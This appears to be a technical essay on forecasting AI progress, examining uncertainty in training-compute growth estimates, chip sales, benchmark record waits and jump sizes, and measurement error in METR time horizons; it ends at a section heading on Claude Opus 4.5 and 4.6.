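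Among frontier models, every bootstrap sample favoured a break in the trend. Epoch AI's preferred version puts growth at 4.2 times a year after 2018 (3.6 to 4.9), down from a faster rate. Epoch AI suggests that researchers had until then been training models far smaller than the available hardware allowed, and that going beyond about 10^22 FLOP required large dedicated clusters, but it is not confident in this explanation. It dates the break to between October 2016 and August 2019, which it calls an 80% interval in the text and a 90% interval in the appendix.

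These comparisons assume that each model's deviation from the line is independent of the others. If shocks are permanent, the level of compute wanders away from any single line, and a broken line will often fit better even though the underlying growth rate never changed. Cross-validation does not remove the problem, because leaving out a tenth of the models at a time mostly tests how well a curve interpolates between past models.

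### Two AlphaGo models

Epoch AI's preferred frontier fit leaves out AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, Go-playing programs that DeepMind built in 2017. Most of their training compute went into simulating games to generate data, so Epoch AI considered them unrepresentative of modern machine learning. The table shows the latest annual growth rate with and without them.

| Curve fitted to frontier models | With the AlphaGo models | Without them |
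|---|---|---|
| One straight line | 5.3 (4.9 to 5.7) | 5.3 (4.9 to 5.7) |
| Two lines that meet | 3.3 (2.8 to 4.1) | 4.2 (3.6 to 4.9) |
| Two lines with a jump | 4.4 (3.7 to 5.3) | 4.8 (3.8 to 6.0) |

Including the two AlphaGo models does not change the single-line fit, but it lowers estimated growth after 2018 from 4.2 to 3.3 times a year when two lines have to meet. Both models are far above the trend just before the break, so they raise the point where the lines join, and the later line needs a shallower slope to reach the models of 2024. Each estimate is just outside the other's 90% interval, so the choice to include or exclude two models changes the result by more than the stated uncertainty allows for. Over five years, projections from these two rates differ by a factor of 3, and projections from the slowest and fastest rates in the table differ by a factor of 10.

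Including the AlphaGo models also makes the date of the break look more certain than it is. The interval for that date runs from December 2016 to January 2018 with them, but extends to August 2019 without them.

When Epoch AI includes the AlphaGo models, it describes the version with growth of 3.3 as the best fit. But two lines with a jump between them fit better by Epoch's own BIC scores (195 against 201), and they give growth of 4.4. A forecaster who always took the best-scoring curve would have moved only from 4.2 to 4.4 after adding the AlphaGo models. The drop to 3.3 depends on both including these outliers and requiring the lines to meet.

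Removing the two programs cuts the single line's cross-validated squared error from 0.74 to 0.53, a drop of more than a quarter. Such a large effect from two programs is typical of heavy tails. But these deviations did not accumulate as shocks do in the random-walk model. The frontier models that followed were back near the trend, because DeepMind had spent heavily on one project and the deviation ended with it. The heavy tail is therefore in how far a single model can depart from the rest of the field. This is a serious problem when forecasting the largest model of a given year and a smaller one when forecasting the ten largest.

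A bootstrap works badly with such points, because about one redraw in seven contains neither AlphaGo model and about one in three contains three or more copies of them in total. Leaving them out is reasonable, but a forecaster who finds a good reason to exclude each upward outlier will have a history with no jumps.

### From GPT-3 to Grok 4

Epoch AI checked its growth rates by extrapolating from GPT-3 to OpenAI's GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Ultra, the two largest models with compute estimates at the time of the check. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in May 2020, used 3 × 10^23 FLOP and was the largest model at the start of the decade. The last two rows of the table use the growth rates that Epoch AI found in data from before GPT-3.

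| Training compute, in 10^25 FLOP | GPT-4, March 2023 | Gemini Ultra, December 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's estimate | 2 | 5 |
| GPT-3 extended at 4 times a year | 1 | 4 |
| GPT-3 extended at 5 times a year | 3 | 8 |
| At 3.2 times, the earlier rate for notable models | 0.8 | 1.8 |
| At 6.9 times, the earlier rate for frontier models | 7 | 27 |

Growth of 4 to 5 times a year fits well, but the data that produced those rates included GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra. The fairer test projects from only the earlier data. Epoch AI considered that projection more uncertain but still reasonably consistent with the outcome, which falls between the two rows.

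The intervals did much worse. Compute grew by a factor of about 4.5 a year from GPT-3 to GPT-4, and 4.3 a year from GPT-3 to Gemini Ultra. Both rates fall outside both 90% intervals, which were 2.7 to 3.8 for notable models and 5.9 to 8.0 for frontier models, so neither interval would have worked in 2020 as a range for future growth. The choice of which models to count mattered more than the uncertainty the bootstrap measured.

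Models released after the 2024 analysis can be used to test the trend on new data. If training compute grew 4 to 5 times a year from Gemini Ultra, it would reach 4.5 to 6.5 × 10^26 FLOP by July 2025. Grok 4, which xAI released that month, falls within that range, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP by Epoch AI's estimate.

Growth in between was uneven. In the data behind Kumar and Manning's *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025), the largest model of 2024 was OpenAI's GPT-4o at 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, less than Gemini Ultra. The yearly maximum fell by 24% in 2024 and then rose 13-fold in 2025. The log-increments are −0.27 and +2.58, compared with a drift of about 1.5. If yearly volatility were 0.5, the first would be more than three standard deviations below average. Temporary deviations from a trend line would produce this kind of drop and catch-up, though two increments cannot establish that as the cause.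 Given swings this large, a one-year range for the largest model should probably be much wider than the interval of 4 to 6 for the growth rate.

The trend has since become harder to track. In September 2026 Epoch AI still listed Grok 4 as the largest known run, although fivefold annual growth would have produced a run of about 3 × 10^27 FLOP by then. Either growth paused or the larger runs are missing from the database. The second is quite possible, because Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) points out that leading developers have published fewer details of their training. A break in training compute during 2026 would probably not be visible in public data yet.

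### The 2022 projection

In 2022 Epoch AI projected the compute of the largest model decades ahead, from a dataset of just over 100 milestone models. It wanted to know when training runs would reach the researcher Ajeya Cotra's estimates of how much compute a transformative AI system might need. The projection had two growth rates, a fast one for the deep learning era since 2010 and a slow one resembling Moore's law, with a doubling every 20 months or so. Each simulated path moved from the fast rate to the slow one around a reversion date R:

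growth rate in year t = (fast rate)^w(t) × (slow rate)^(1−w(t))

w(t) = exp(−(t − 2022)² / (2(R − 2022)²))

The weight w starts at 1 and declines. Epoch AI describes it as reaching one-half at the reversion date, though the formula gives 0.61.

For each of 10,000 paths, Epoch AI resampled the models from both eras with replacement, refitted the growth rates and drew a reversion date. It used its judgment to set the distribution of reversion dates, adapting an earlier analysis of how long spending on training could outpace the economy. In the three resulting scenarios, fast growth would last another 8 years if computing became cheaper slowly, 12 years if it did so at a moderate pace and 18 years if it did so quickly. Epoch AI weighted these scenarios at 75%, 20% and 5%, which it called its best guesses.

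The slow rate also depends partly on judgment. The data before 2010 were too sparse to estimate it well, so Epoch AI averaged its estimate with the rate implied by a 20-month doubling time. It acknowledged that this artificially increased the estimate's precision.

Each path was a smooth curve set by its growth rates and reversion date, with no random variation from year to year, so the spread between paths in the first few years came almost entirely from uncertainty about the slope. For 2025, the median was 8 × 10^25 FLOP and the range was 2.1 × 10^25 to 1.4 × 10^26.

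Grok 4, at 5 × 10^26, is 3.6 times the top of that range. The miss is less clear if the projection refers to the beginning of 2025, when the largest known model was still Gemini Ultra, which was inside the range and below the median. Moving the range forward half a year doubles its upper end. Grok 4 is then 1.8 times the upper end, which is within the error of many compute estimates. Still, a smooth path could not reproduce a record that was below the median in January and above the range by July.

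Adding yearly shocks to the projection would have raised the upper end of its 95% range to about 4.7 × 10^26, close to Grok 4's training compute. This assumes a volatility of 0.5, which gives three independent shocks a combined standard deviation of 0.87, and includes the uncertainty already in the projection.

The range is also lopsided. It extends a factor of 3.7 below the median but 1.7 above, because the only structural break the simulation allows is a slowdown in growth, but the outcome was on the high side. The 2030 range, from 10^26.71 to 10^29.47, is lopsided in the same way. Training compute will exceed this range if it grows by more than about 3.6 times a year from Grok 4 to mid-2030, which is slower than its recent growth.

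The reversion dates, which were set by judgment, matter more further ahead. In the projection, training runs pass the median of Cotra's estimates in August 2046, with a 95% interval from June 2039 to July 2060. Epoch AI called these results projections rather than predictions because they show what naively extending past trends would imply.

### Forecasts of the number of large models

Some laws apply to models above a compute threshold, such as 10^25 FLOP in the EU's AI Act, so governments want to know how many models will exceed it. Kumar and Manning started from total compute for AI work, divided it between training and other uses, and distributed the training share over models of different sizes in the proportions seen from 2017 to 2023. They estimated that 103 to 306 models would exceed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028 (90% interval), with a median of 165. For 10^26 FLOP, the interval was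 45 to 148, with a median of 81.

Kumar and Manning combined two estimates of the annual growth in total compute. The total compute of known training runs grew by a factor of 6.3 a year between 2017 and 2023, while Dean's *Compute Forecast* (2025), a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario, gives a factor of 3.4. They gave Dean's figure three times as much weight, which produced a median of 4.1, and added normal noise with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.5 to this growth factor.

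That noise is small, with a standard deviation of about 0.12 on the logarithmic scale, about a quarter of the volatility of 0.5 used in the examples so far. The 90% range for total compute after four years is a factor of 1.5 either way if each simulation draws the noise afresh every year, and a factor of 2.2 if one draw applies to all four years. Under this distribution, growth of 6.3 times a year is more than four standard deviations above the median and has a probability below 1 in 100,000, yet it is one of the two estimates from which Kumar and Manning calculated that median. When two sources disagree this much, the gap between them is a better guide to the uncertainty than a normal distribution around their weighted average.

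The two figures also measure different things. Dean expected the world's stock of AI computing power to grow by a factor of 2.25 a year and the leading company's share of it by a factor of 1.5, so that company's computing power would grow by a factor of about 3.4. Kumar and Manning applied this higher figure to the whole industry.

Kumar and Manning tested their model on 2020 to 2023, and its 90% intervals contained every observed count. This is weaker evidence for the forecast than they thought, because they had fitted the model to data from 2017 to 2023, which includes the test years, and because the predicted and actual counts were both zero in four of the 12 cases with fixed thresholds.

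A month later, Epoch AI made a forecast that put more of the uncertainty into explicit scenarios. In the median scenario, training compute grows 4.6 times a year through rising investment, cheaper computing and longer runs, and 235 models exceed 10^26 FLOP by 2030. The count is 61 in a conservative scenario, where investment levels off after current projects, and 528 in an aggressive one. Each scenario has an 80% interval that covers uncertainty in the inputs that all three scenarios share. The difference between the conservative and aggressive counts, a factor of almost 9, comes from judgments about investment and the number of developers.

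Epoch AI checked those judgments against physical limits. The first version of its projection implied that training in 2030 would use an implausible amount of electricity, so it lowered the projected cost of that year's largest cluster by about a third in the median scenario, to $200 billion, and by half in the aggressive one, to $1 trillion. This is a sensible way to limit an upper tail that the historical data cannot determine.

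Compute is also heavy-tailed across the models of a single year, with a few near the frontier and many far below it. Epoch AI used the historical distribution and found that swapping one unusual year's distribution for another's could change the forecast count by a factor of up to 2. This kind of heavy tail can exist even if total growth is steady.

### Longer lead times and longer runs

Epoch AI also argued in 2025 that compute growth would slow. It reasoned that nobody will spend hundreds of billions of dollars on training without evidence of returns, so investors scale up in steps and wait for the results of each one. Larger steps take longer. A developer can rent chips worth up to $30 million almost at once, but needs about half a year to buy chips worth up to $1 billion and one to two years to build a data centre costing several billion. A new cutting-edge chip factory takes four to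 five years. Epoch AI's best guess was that each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to the lead time. OpenAI's compute, then worth over $15 billion and growing 2.2 times a year, would be worth a trillion dollars around 2030 on the old trend but only around 2035 with longer lead times.

The argument applies to a company's stock of computing power, but training runs could keep growing fivefold for another year or two if companies used more of their stock for training. The main objection is that lead times can shrink. xAI completed its first Colossus data centre in 122 days, although such projects typically take one to two years.

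Spending had not slowed by late 2026. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Anthropic's spending on compute was growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, and Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Epoch AI also found from satellite and permit data that the computing power of the largest data centre had doubled every seven months since August 2024. Projects under way in 2026 reflect decisions from one or two years earlier, so these figures don't refute the argument.

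Another possible break has a clearer cause, which is that training runs may stop getting longer. Epoch AI estimates in *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* that runs have been getting about 1.4 times longer each year and would last a full year around 2029, with a 90% interval of 2026 to 2036. It thinks runs longer than a year are unlikely. If durations stopped growing and nothing else changed, annual growth in training compute would fall from fivefold to about 3.6-fold. The forecaster knows roughly how large this break would be but can date it only to within a decade.

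### Chip sales and installed capacity

Training compute is easy to confuse with chip sales (the computing power of the AI chips sold in a quarter) and installed capacity (the computing power of all the chips sold so far). A single training run uses only a small part of the installed chips, and only for a few months.

| Quantity | Growth per year | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute of frontier language models | 5 times | since 2020 |
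| Chip sales | about 6 times | 2023 |
| Chip sales | 2.5 times | since 2024 |
| Installed capacity | 3 times | 2025 |
| Installed capacity | 2.6 times | year to mid-2026 |
| OpenAI's computing power | about 4 times | 2024 and 2025 |

The two figures for chip sales come from Isabel Juniewicz and Josh You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, which Epoch AI published in October 2026. Juniewicz and You linked the 2023 surge to the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4 and to Nvidia's H100 chip. An earlier Epoch AI estimate, Luke Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, fitted one trend to sales since 2022 and found growth of 3.3 times a year, with a 90% interval of 2.7 to 4.1. One year of 6-fold growth and two of 2.5-fold growth average out at 3.3, so the single trend was an average of fast and slow growth. The newer estimate of 2.5 times a year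 is below that interval.

Installed capacity reacts more slowly than chip sales. Suppose yearly sales grow sixfold once and then 2.5-fold each year, from 1 to 6, 15, 37.5 and 93.75. The installed total grows 7-fold, 3.1-fold, 2.7-fold and 2.6-fold, approaching the growth rate of sales only after several years. A forecaster who tracked only installed capacity would have seen the 2024 slowdown late. The real figures follow a similar pattern. Epoch AI estimates that installed capacity tripled in 2025, and its *Data Insights* puts growth in the year to mid-2026 at 2.6-fold.

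Even the growth of installed capacity depends on the task. The 2.6-fold figure counts peak 8-bit operations. Capacity for running AI agents, which need a lot of fast memory, grew 4.6-fold in a year, with a 90% interval of 4.2 to 5.1, according to the Russian technology site iXBT in *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026). Most of the difference between the two growth figures came from Nvidia's Blackwell generation. Epoch AI calculates that a top Blackwell chip has 8 times the agent capacity of Nvidia's older H200, and that the next generation will add only a factor of about 2.2 over Blackwell.

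New chip generations make sales growth uneven too. Epoch AI found some signs of a further slowdown in sales since 2024, but they were not statistically significant and might reflect a lull between generations, since Nvidia had not yet recorded sales of its new Rubin chips. Shipments of Google's TPU chips, measured in computing power, doubled in one quarter of 2026. Where companies report only yearly or half-yearly figures, Epoch AI's *AI chip sales* also spreads the sales evenly over the quarters. This removes shocks within those periods from the data, so volatility estimated from quarterly sales is too low.

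2023 may have been the last year of faster growth, or it may have been a single extraordinary year. The gap between 6-fold and 2.5-fold growth is 0.88 in natural logs, less than two standard deviations if yearly volatility is 0.5. If the growth rate changed lastingly, the forecast should start from 2.5 times a year. If 2023 was one large shock and the underlying rate stayed constant, the average over all years, about 3.3, is the better estimate. The two forecasts differ by a factor of 2.3 after three years, and the ten or eleven quarters since the start of 2024 are too few to tell which is right.

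If chip sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year, training compute cannot grow fivefold a year forever, but the limit is not close. If an H100 performs 10^15 operations a second and runs at 40% of that on average, as Dean assumes, training Grok 4 took the equivalent of about 40,000 H100s running for a year. That is 0.4% of the 10 million H100-equivalents that Dean estimated for the world in early 2025. With training compute growing 5-fold a year and installed capacity 2.6-fold, the largest run would need a tenth of the world's capacity after about five years. Companies will probably reach the limits of their own budgets before then.

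A forecast range for training compute should include the chance of a break in the trend as well as yearly shocks. Growth seems to have changed around 2018 among frontier models, around 2020 among the largest language models, and around the start of 2024 in chip sales. If the growth rate changes once every eight years on average, by an amount with a standard deviation of 0.5 (both figures are judgments), breaks add a variance of about 1.3 over five years. Independent yearly shocks with a volatility of 0.5 add 1.25. Over ten years, the breaks add about 10 and the shocks only 2.5, because a changed growth rate affects every later year. Neither Epoch AI's bootstrap intervals for the growth rate nor Kumar and Manning's normal noise includes the risk of breaks.

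## Benchmark records: long waits and sudden jumps

The best score on a benchmark stays the same until someone beats it, so a plot of records over time looks like a staircase. A forecaster has to estimate how long the current record will last and how much the next one will improve on it. Yin and Wang found heavy-tailed waits between records in every field they examined, but a forecaster can infer very little about the size of the jumps from that finding alone.

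### Records among independent attempts

The simplest theory of records treats every attempt as an independent draw from the same distribution. Each of the first n attempts is equally likely to be the best so far, so attempt n sets a record with probability 1/n. The expected number of records is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n, or about 5.2 for 100 attempts and 7.5 for 1,000. As Krug shows in *Records in a changing world*, a record at one attempt does not change the chance of a record at any other. The variance of the record count is therefore below its mean, about 3.6 compared with 5.2 for 100 attempts.

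Multiplying the chances of failure at each of the next w attempts gives

P(no record in the next w attempts) = n / (n + w)

After 100 attempts, the chance of no record is one half over the next 100 attempts and one in ten over the next 900. Doubling a long wait only halves its probability, so the tail index is 1 and the average wait is infinite. Krug points out that if someone sets a record at attempt 1,000, the previous record came on average at about attempt 500, but the expected wait for the next one is infinite.

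The formula holds for any continuous distribution of scores, because the timing of records depends only on how the scores rank. *On the Role of Global Warming on the Statistics of Record-Breaking Temperatures* derives an infinite average wait even for temperatures that follow a normal distribution. The size of the jumps does depend on the distribution, so long waits are not evidence of large jumps. If scores are exponentially distributed, each record beats the last by an amount with the same distribution, so the jumps are mild even though the average wait is infinite. If scores have a power-law tail, the jumps do too.

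### Waits in nine fields

Yin and Wang collected 6.8 million attempts at about 6,700 tasks, including protein structures, programming contests and a laboratory experiment in which people built wheels. Of these attempts, 5.8 million come from the data-science contest site Kaggle. The AI data include only about 27 algorithms per task, a small sample for measuring a power law.

Starting from each attempt, Yin and Wang counted the attempts until the next record. These waits have a heavy tail, with a tail index between 1 and 2, but it is lighter than the tail for independent draws. Records also accumulate faster than they would with independent draws, but slower than if every attempt had the same chance of setting a record.

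In Yin and Wang's data, a long time since the last record predicts further waiting, whereas among independent draws it does not help predict when the next record will come. They also found that the variance of the record count grows roughly as the square of its mean, so when the average count doubles, the standard deviation roughly doubles too. For independent records, it would rise by about 41%. More attempts therefore do little to reduce the relative uncertainty, because some tasks accumulate records quickly while others stall.

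A mixture of easy and hard tasks could explain part of this. Suppose each attempt sets a record with a fixed chance, 2% on half the tasks and 10% on the other half. After a large number of attempts n, the average number of records is 0.06n and the standard deviation across tasks is about 0.04n, so the variance grows as the square of the mean. Long waits would also predict further long waits, because they are more common on the hard tasks. Steady improvement can produce a similar pattern. According to *On the records* (2017), successive waits are positively correlated when the average quality of attempts rises in a straight line. A forecaster can learn a task's rate from its own history if tasks differ only in difficulty, but that history helps less if a long wait itself makes further waiting more likely.

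### Radical and incremental innovation

Yin and Wang explain their results with a model in which a solution has many components, each scored between 0 and 1, and its performance is a weighted sum of those scores. With a fixed probability, an attempt is radical and draws new random scores for all components. Otherwise it is incremental, and the innovator redraws the score of one component of the best existing solution. Once that component improves, innovators move on to the next one.

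The model assumes infinitely many components, so innovators never run out of parts to improve. It also assumes that radical attempts vary more than all the accumulated incremental gains. After n attempts, Q of them since the last record, the chance of waiting at least w more is approximately

P(wait ≥ w) ≈ n / (n + w) × Q / (Q + w)

Each factor has the same form as the formula for independent draws. The factor with n is the chance that no radical attempt succeeds. It depends on n because a radical attempt must beat everything tried before. The factor with Q is the chance that no incremental attempt succeeds. Its count restarts after each record because the innovator has moved to a new component. The table shows the formula's results after 100 attempts.

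| Attempts since the last record | Median wait | Average wait | Chance of waiting at least 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 8 | 1% |
| 10 | 8 | 26 | 5% |
| 50 | 28 | 69 | 17% |
| Any number, independent draws | 100 | infinite | 50% |

Records come in bursts in this model because each one opens a new component to improvement. For waits much longer than n, the tail index is 2, the border between finite and infinite variance. The number of records in n attempts grows in proportion to n/ln n, and its relative spread shrinks only as 1/√(ln n). Going from 100 attempts to 10,000 therefore reduces the relative spread by only 29%.

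The share of radical attempts cancels out of the formula. Yin and Wang regard this as a strength, since it would explain why such different fields look alike. But it also means forecasters cannot use waiting times to estimate how often radical leaps occur. The model's assumption that radical attempts vary more is also untested, because the three patterns it reproduces concern only the timing and number of records.

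One separately tested prediction is that records should come faster when innovators can see the best solution and refine it. In a series of programming contests, the organisers first published all solutions immediately and later hid them for the first two days. Open phases produced about 2.3 times as many records as hidden phases of the same length. In data-science contests with hidden solutions, current record holders kept setting records at a nearly constant rate, while everyone else's rate fell roughly as 1/n. Yin and Wang expect the same difference between AI developers who publish their models and those who do not.

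### The size of the next improvement

Speedrunners compete to finish a video game as fast as possible, and their records go back much further than those of most benchmarks. Erdil and Sevilla (2023), in *Power-Law Trends in Speedrunning and Machine Learning*, used 1,731 world records in 25 categories to study how the size of improvements changes. In their model, improvements shrink as a power of their number in the sequence:

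ln(size of improvement t) = a + b ln t + e

The error e follows a normal distribution. In this random-effects model, a and b vary between categories around a shared average, so the estimates for a category with few records also use data from the others. For speedruns, the size of an improvement is the logarithm of the ratio of the old record time to the new one. The average b was −0.93, so the tenth improvement was typically about 12% as large as the first.

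Erdil and Sevilla fitted the model to the first ten records in each category and predicted the size of later improvements. Their average error was 0.59%, compared with 0.77% for a forecast of no improvement. In another test, they simulated both the timing and size of new records eight weeks ahead. On a measure that gives more weight to large misses, their error was 3.17%, compared with 3.99% for a forecast of no change.

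For machine learning, they used 1,552 improvements on 435 benchmarks from Papers with Code, up to November 2021. They measured the error rate in log-odds, the logarithm of the error rate divided by the success rate. The value of b was −0.57, so improvements shrank more slowly than in speedrunning. On 254 benchmarks, they hid the last improvement and predicted it from the earlier ones. The model's error was 16.9%, compared with 24.0% for a forecast of no change. The no-change forecast was easy to beat because every hidden result was an improvement. A model in which improvements shrink exponentially did almost as well, with an error of 17.3%.

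Suppose a benchmark has seen ten improvements and its best error rate is 20%. With the model's average values, the median next improvement takes the error to 19.2%, and the 95% range runs from 19.9% to 14.4%. The largest improvement in that range is roughly 54 times the smallest. Erdil and Sevilla estimate that about one in 50 improvements is ten times the recent size. Here, an improvement that large would cut the error from 20% to 12.7%.

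They conclude that large sudden improvements are unlikely but possible. In support, they report that about 2% of the model's errors were a factor of 7.4 or more, as a normal distribution would predict. Beyond that point, the estimates depend on the assumed distribution. Under the model, which has a standard deviation of 1.08, the chance of an improvement 100 times the median is about 1 in 100,000. Under a power law with a tail index of 2 that started from 1 in 50 at ten times the median, the chance would be 1 in 5,000. There are too few data to distinguish between the two.

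The model also leaves out structural breaks. A few of the 25 speedrunning histories switched suddenly from slow to faster progress, but Erdil and Sevilla had too few examples to model these shifts. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) likewise calls the evidence on sudden improvements in AI highly limited.

### Jumps in the history of technology

A longer historical record comes from AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI. Its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) looked for sudden jumps in 38 technological trends and measured each jump by how many years early it arrived. For example, if a quantity has been growing by 2 units a year and then rises from 600 to 800 in five years, it has made 100 years of progress at the old rate in 5 years, a discontinuity of 95 years.

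AI Impacts found ten events that clearly broke with the earlier trend and were each worth at least a century of progress. They include the first transatlantic telegraph cable, nuclear weapons and the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic. About 32% of the trends it studied had at least one such jump, and these jumps made up 1.4% of new data points and 14% of total progress. AI Impacts chose trends that seemed likely to contain jumps, so it treats these figures as a loose upper bound for similar trends.

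This base rate is hard to apply to AI because a year of progress is a larger jump when growth is faster. A century of growth at 2% a year multiplies a quantity by about 7. For a quantity growing fivefold a year, a ten-year discontinuity would require a jump by a factor of nearly 10 million. AI Impacts found no ten-year discontinuity in chess ratings between 1984 and 2018, or in image recognition when the neural network AlexNet appeared in 2012. Both fields could still have had jumps that mattered a great deal to people using the technology.

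The size of a jump also depends on the trend it is measured against. The steamship Great Eastern was about 400 years ahead of an exponential trend in ship size but only 11 to 13 years ahead of a hyperbolic one. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, adds that a jump is often the start of faster growth. The record temperature for superconductors rose by 0.41 degrees a year before a jump in 1987 and by 5.7 degrees a year afterwards.

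Some jumps come from thresholds. Aeroplanes got faster for years, but could not set a record for crossing the Atlantic until they could fly about 1,600 miles. Grace argues that an observer who followed speed and range separately could have predicted a similar jump when intercontinental missiles arrived. Benchmarks can have thresholds too. If a model must get all ten steps of a task right, raising its success rate per step from 80% to 95% raises its score from 11% to 60%.

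*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Google DeepMind, 2025) cites evidence that many sudden gains in language models disappear on a scoring scale that gives partial credit. But it notes that people often care whether the whole task succeeds, and that researchers may find the smoother scale only after the jump. In the studies it reviews, models rarely went from chance to above 90% in one step. The two examples it describes both involved a roughly tenfold or greater increase in training compute.

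### Attempts and months

Yin and Wang count waits in attempts, but a forecaster usually needs a date. The two are interchangeable if the number of attempts per year stays constant. If the total number of attempts doubles every year, the formula for independent draws gives a chance of 1/2^t of no record in t years, so the average wait is 1.4 years, although it is infinite when counted in attempts. Krug shows more generally that when attempts grow by a factor of *a* each period, the chance of a record in a period approaches (*a* − 1)/*a*.

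Erdil and Sevilla found that the calendar time between records was roughly constant or grew slowly, for both speedruns and machine learning. If the rate of attempts were constant, the gap would grow about 2.7-fold with each record. They are sceptical that growing effort alone explains the difference, because the theory can fit any series of records if the rate of attempts and the distribution of scores can be chosen freely.

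Epoch AI calculated in July 2026 that OpenAI's GPT-4 led the ECI for 352 days, from its release on 14 March 2023 until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it on 29 February 2024. The next-longest lead, by OpenAI's o1, lasted 98 days. The 17 leaders since GPT-4 had a median lead of about seven weeks, and the 16 completed leads averaged about 49 days. If leads ended at random at that average rate, only about 1 in 1,300 would last as long as GPT-4's.

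Still, the long wait is weak evidence of a heavy tail, because conditions changed. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* attributes the shorter leads to fiercer competition and describes GPT-4 as an outlier at launch. When more developers release strong models, the same number of attempts takes less time. The day before Claude 3 Opus arrived, a forecaster who assumed long waits predict longer ones would have expected GPT-4 to stay ahead for months.

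The count of leaders is also sensitive to small differences in score, because Epoch AI counts any higher score as a new lead. In its July data, GPT-5.5 Pro led Claude Fable 5 by 0.3 points, while each model's uncertainty interval was more than 10 points wide. A slightly higher score for Claude Fable 5 would have ended GPT-5.5 Pro's lead after 47 days. Epoch AI notes that several leads would be somewhat longer if it counted only statistically significant changes.

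### Ceilings

A model cannot score above 100%, and if 3% of a test's answer key is wrong, a model that answers every question correctly scores 97%. Records stop rising near this ceiling even if capability keeps growing, so a long wait for a new record there reflects the test's limits more than the pace of AI progress.

Erdil and Sevilla saw no sign of ceilings in their data, which end in 2021. In their model, total improvement has no limit when b is above −1, and the value for machine learning was −0.57. But they suspected that most benchmarks have a lowest achievable error above zero, and they expected progress to slow near it. Yin and Wang's model also has no ceiling, because its supply of components never runs out.

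Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, examined 60 language-model benchmarks and found high or very high saturation in 29. They call a benchmark saturated when the top models' scores are statistically indistinguishable and close to the best achievable, and stagnant when the scores bunch together well below that level. A new kind of model may end stagnation. Forecasters should treat the two differently because only stagnation leaves room for a large jump.

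The index used by Akhtar and colleagues does not separate them in practice, because it takes the best score so far as the ceiling. It compares the gap between the first and fifth models with the expected noise, and it treats a test of n questions as if it had only √n. Suppose the top model scores 90% and the fifth 88% on a test of 1,000 questions. The index, which runs from 0 to 1, is then 0.94, which counts as very high saturation. With all 1,000 questions counted, it would be 0.13, which counts as low. When Akhtar and colleagues counted every question, only 18% of benchmarks stayed in the same category, though their ranking changed little. The figure of 29 is therefore a rough indication of how common ceilings are.

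### Why technology costs look smoother

Farmer and Lafond found mild tails in technology costs, but the waits between records can still be heavy-tailed. Their data consist of yearly changes in cost, so a year without a record appears as a change of zero, which is not extreme. A long wait can leave a quantity far below its forecast, though by no more than the growth expected during the wait. Only large jumps can produce large upward surprises, and the evidence for heavy tails is much weaker for jump sizes than for waits.

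A technology's cost also reflects progress on many parts, whereas a benchmark may test one narrow skill. If 100 parts contribute equally and their shocks are independent, with finite variance, the total is a tenth as volatile as a single part. DeepMind's researchers use this argument to explain why general AI capability should advance more smoothly than performance on individual tasks. They add that when one part depends on others, a breakthrough in that part has little effect until the others catch up. They cite a study by Owen that predicted scores on broad benchmarks to within 20 percentage points after a tenfold increase in compute, but found individual tasks often unpredictable. An error of 20 points is still large on a scale from 0 to 100.

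The smoothing is weaker when the same event moves many parts at once. For example, a new training method might improve mathematics, coding and reasoning together, and averaging over more benchmarks would not remove the resulting jump. If the shocks to any two parts have a correlation of 0.25, the total is at least half as volatile as a single part, however many parts there are.

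## Measurement error in AI time horizons

METR's time horizon combines results on more than 200 tasks, so it should move more smoothly than the record on a single benchmark. But each estimate has a large error. For one leading model in late 2025, METR's 95% confidence interval ran from under 2 hours to over 20. A forecaster who fits a random walk to time horizons has to work out how much of the change from one model to the next is measurement error, because only growth shocks accumulate over a forecast.

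### From passes and failures to a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method with 170 tasks, and METR has since expanded the suite to 228. One of the shortest, picking out the shell script from a list of four files, takes a person about 3 seconds. One of the longer ones, speeding up a program that tests trading strategies, takes an engineer about 8 hours. The tasks belong to about 80 families of up to 20 similar tasks.

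METR pays skilled professionals to attempt most of the tasks against the clock and takes the geometric mean of the successful times as the task's length. For 29% of tasks it has no valid human time and uses an expert's estimate instead. Each AI model then attempts each task six to eight times, and each attempt either passes or fails. METR fits a logistic curve that relates a model's chance of success to the length of the task:

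p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the human time, and h and β are fitted separately for each model. When t equals h, the chance of success is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. The slope β determines how quickly success falls off on longer tasks. METR chooses the h and β that maximise

Σ w × [S ln p + (1 − S) ln(1 − p)]

where the sum runs over tasks and S is the share of the model's attempts at a task that passed. The weight w is 1 divided by the square root of the family's size, so a family of 16 similar tasks counts as much as four unrelated tasks.

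On this curve, the horizon at any other success rate q is h × (1/q − 1)^(1/β), so the 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β). In December 2025 METR put the 50% horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 49 minutes and its 80% horizon at 27 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. The 80% horizon is about an eleventh of the 50% horizon, which implies a β of about 0.58. With that β, the model passes just over 70% of attempts at one-hour tasks and 28% at 24-hour tasks.

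Kwa and colleagues at METR computed the confidence interval with a hierarchical bootstrap over task families, tasks and attempts, using 10,000 redraws. They kept the human times fixed in every redraw, so the interval doesn't account for error in those times.

### Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6

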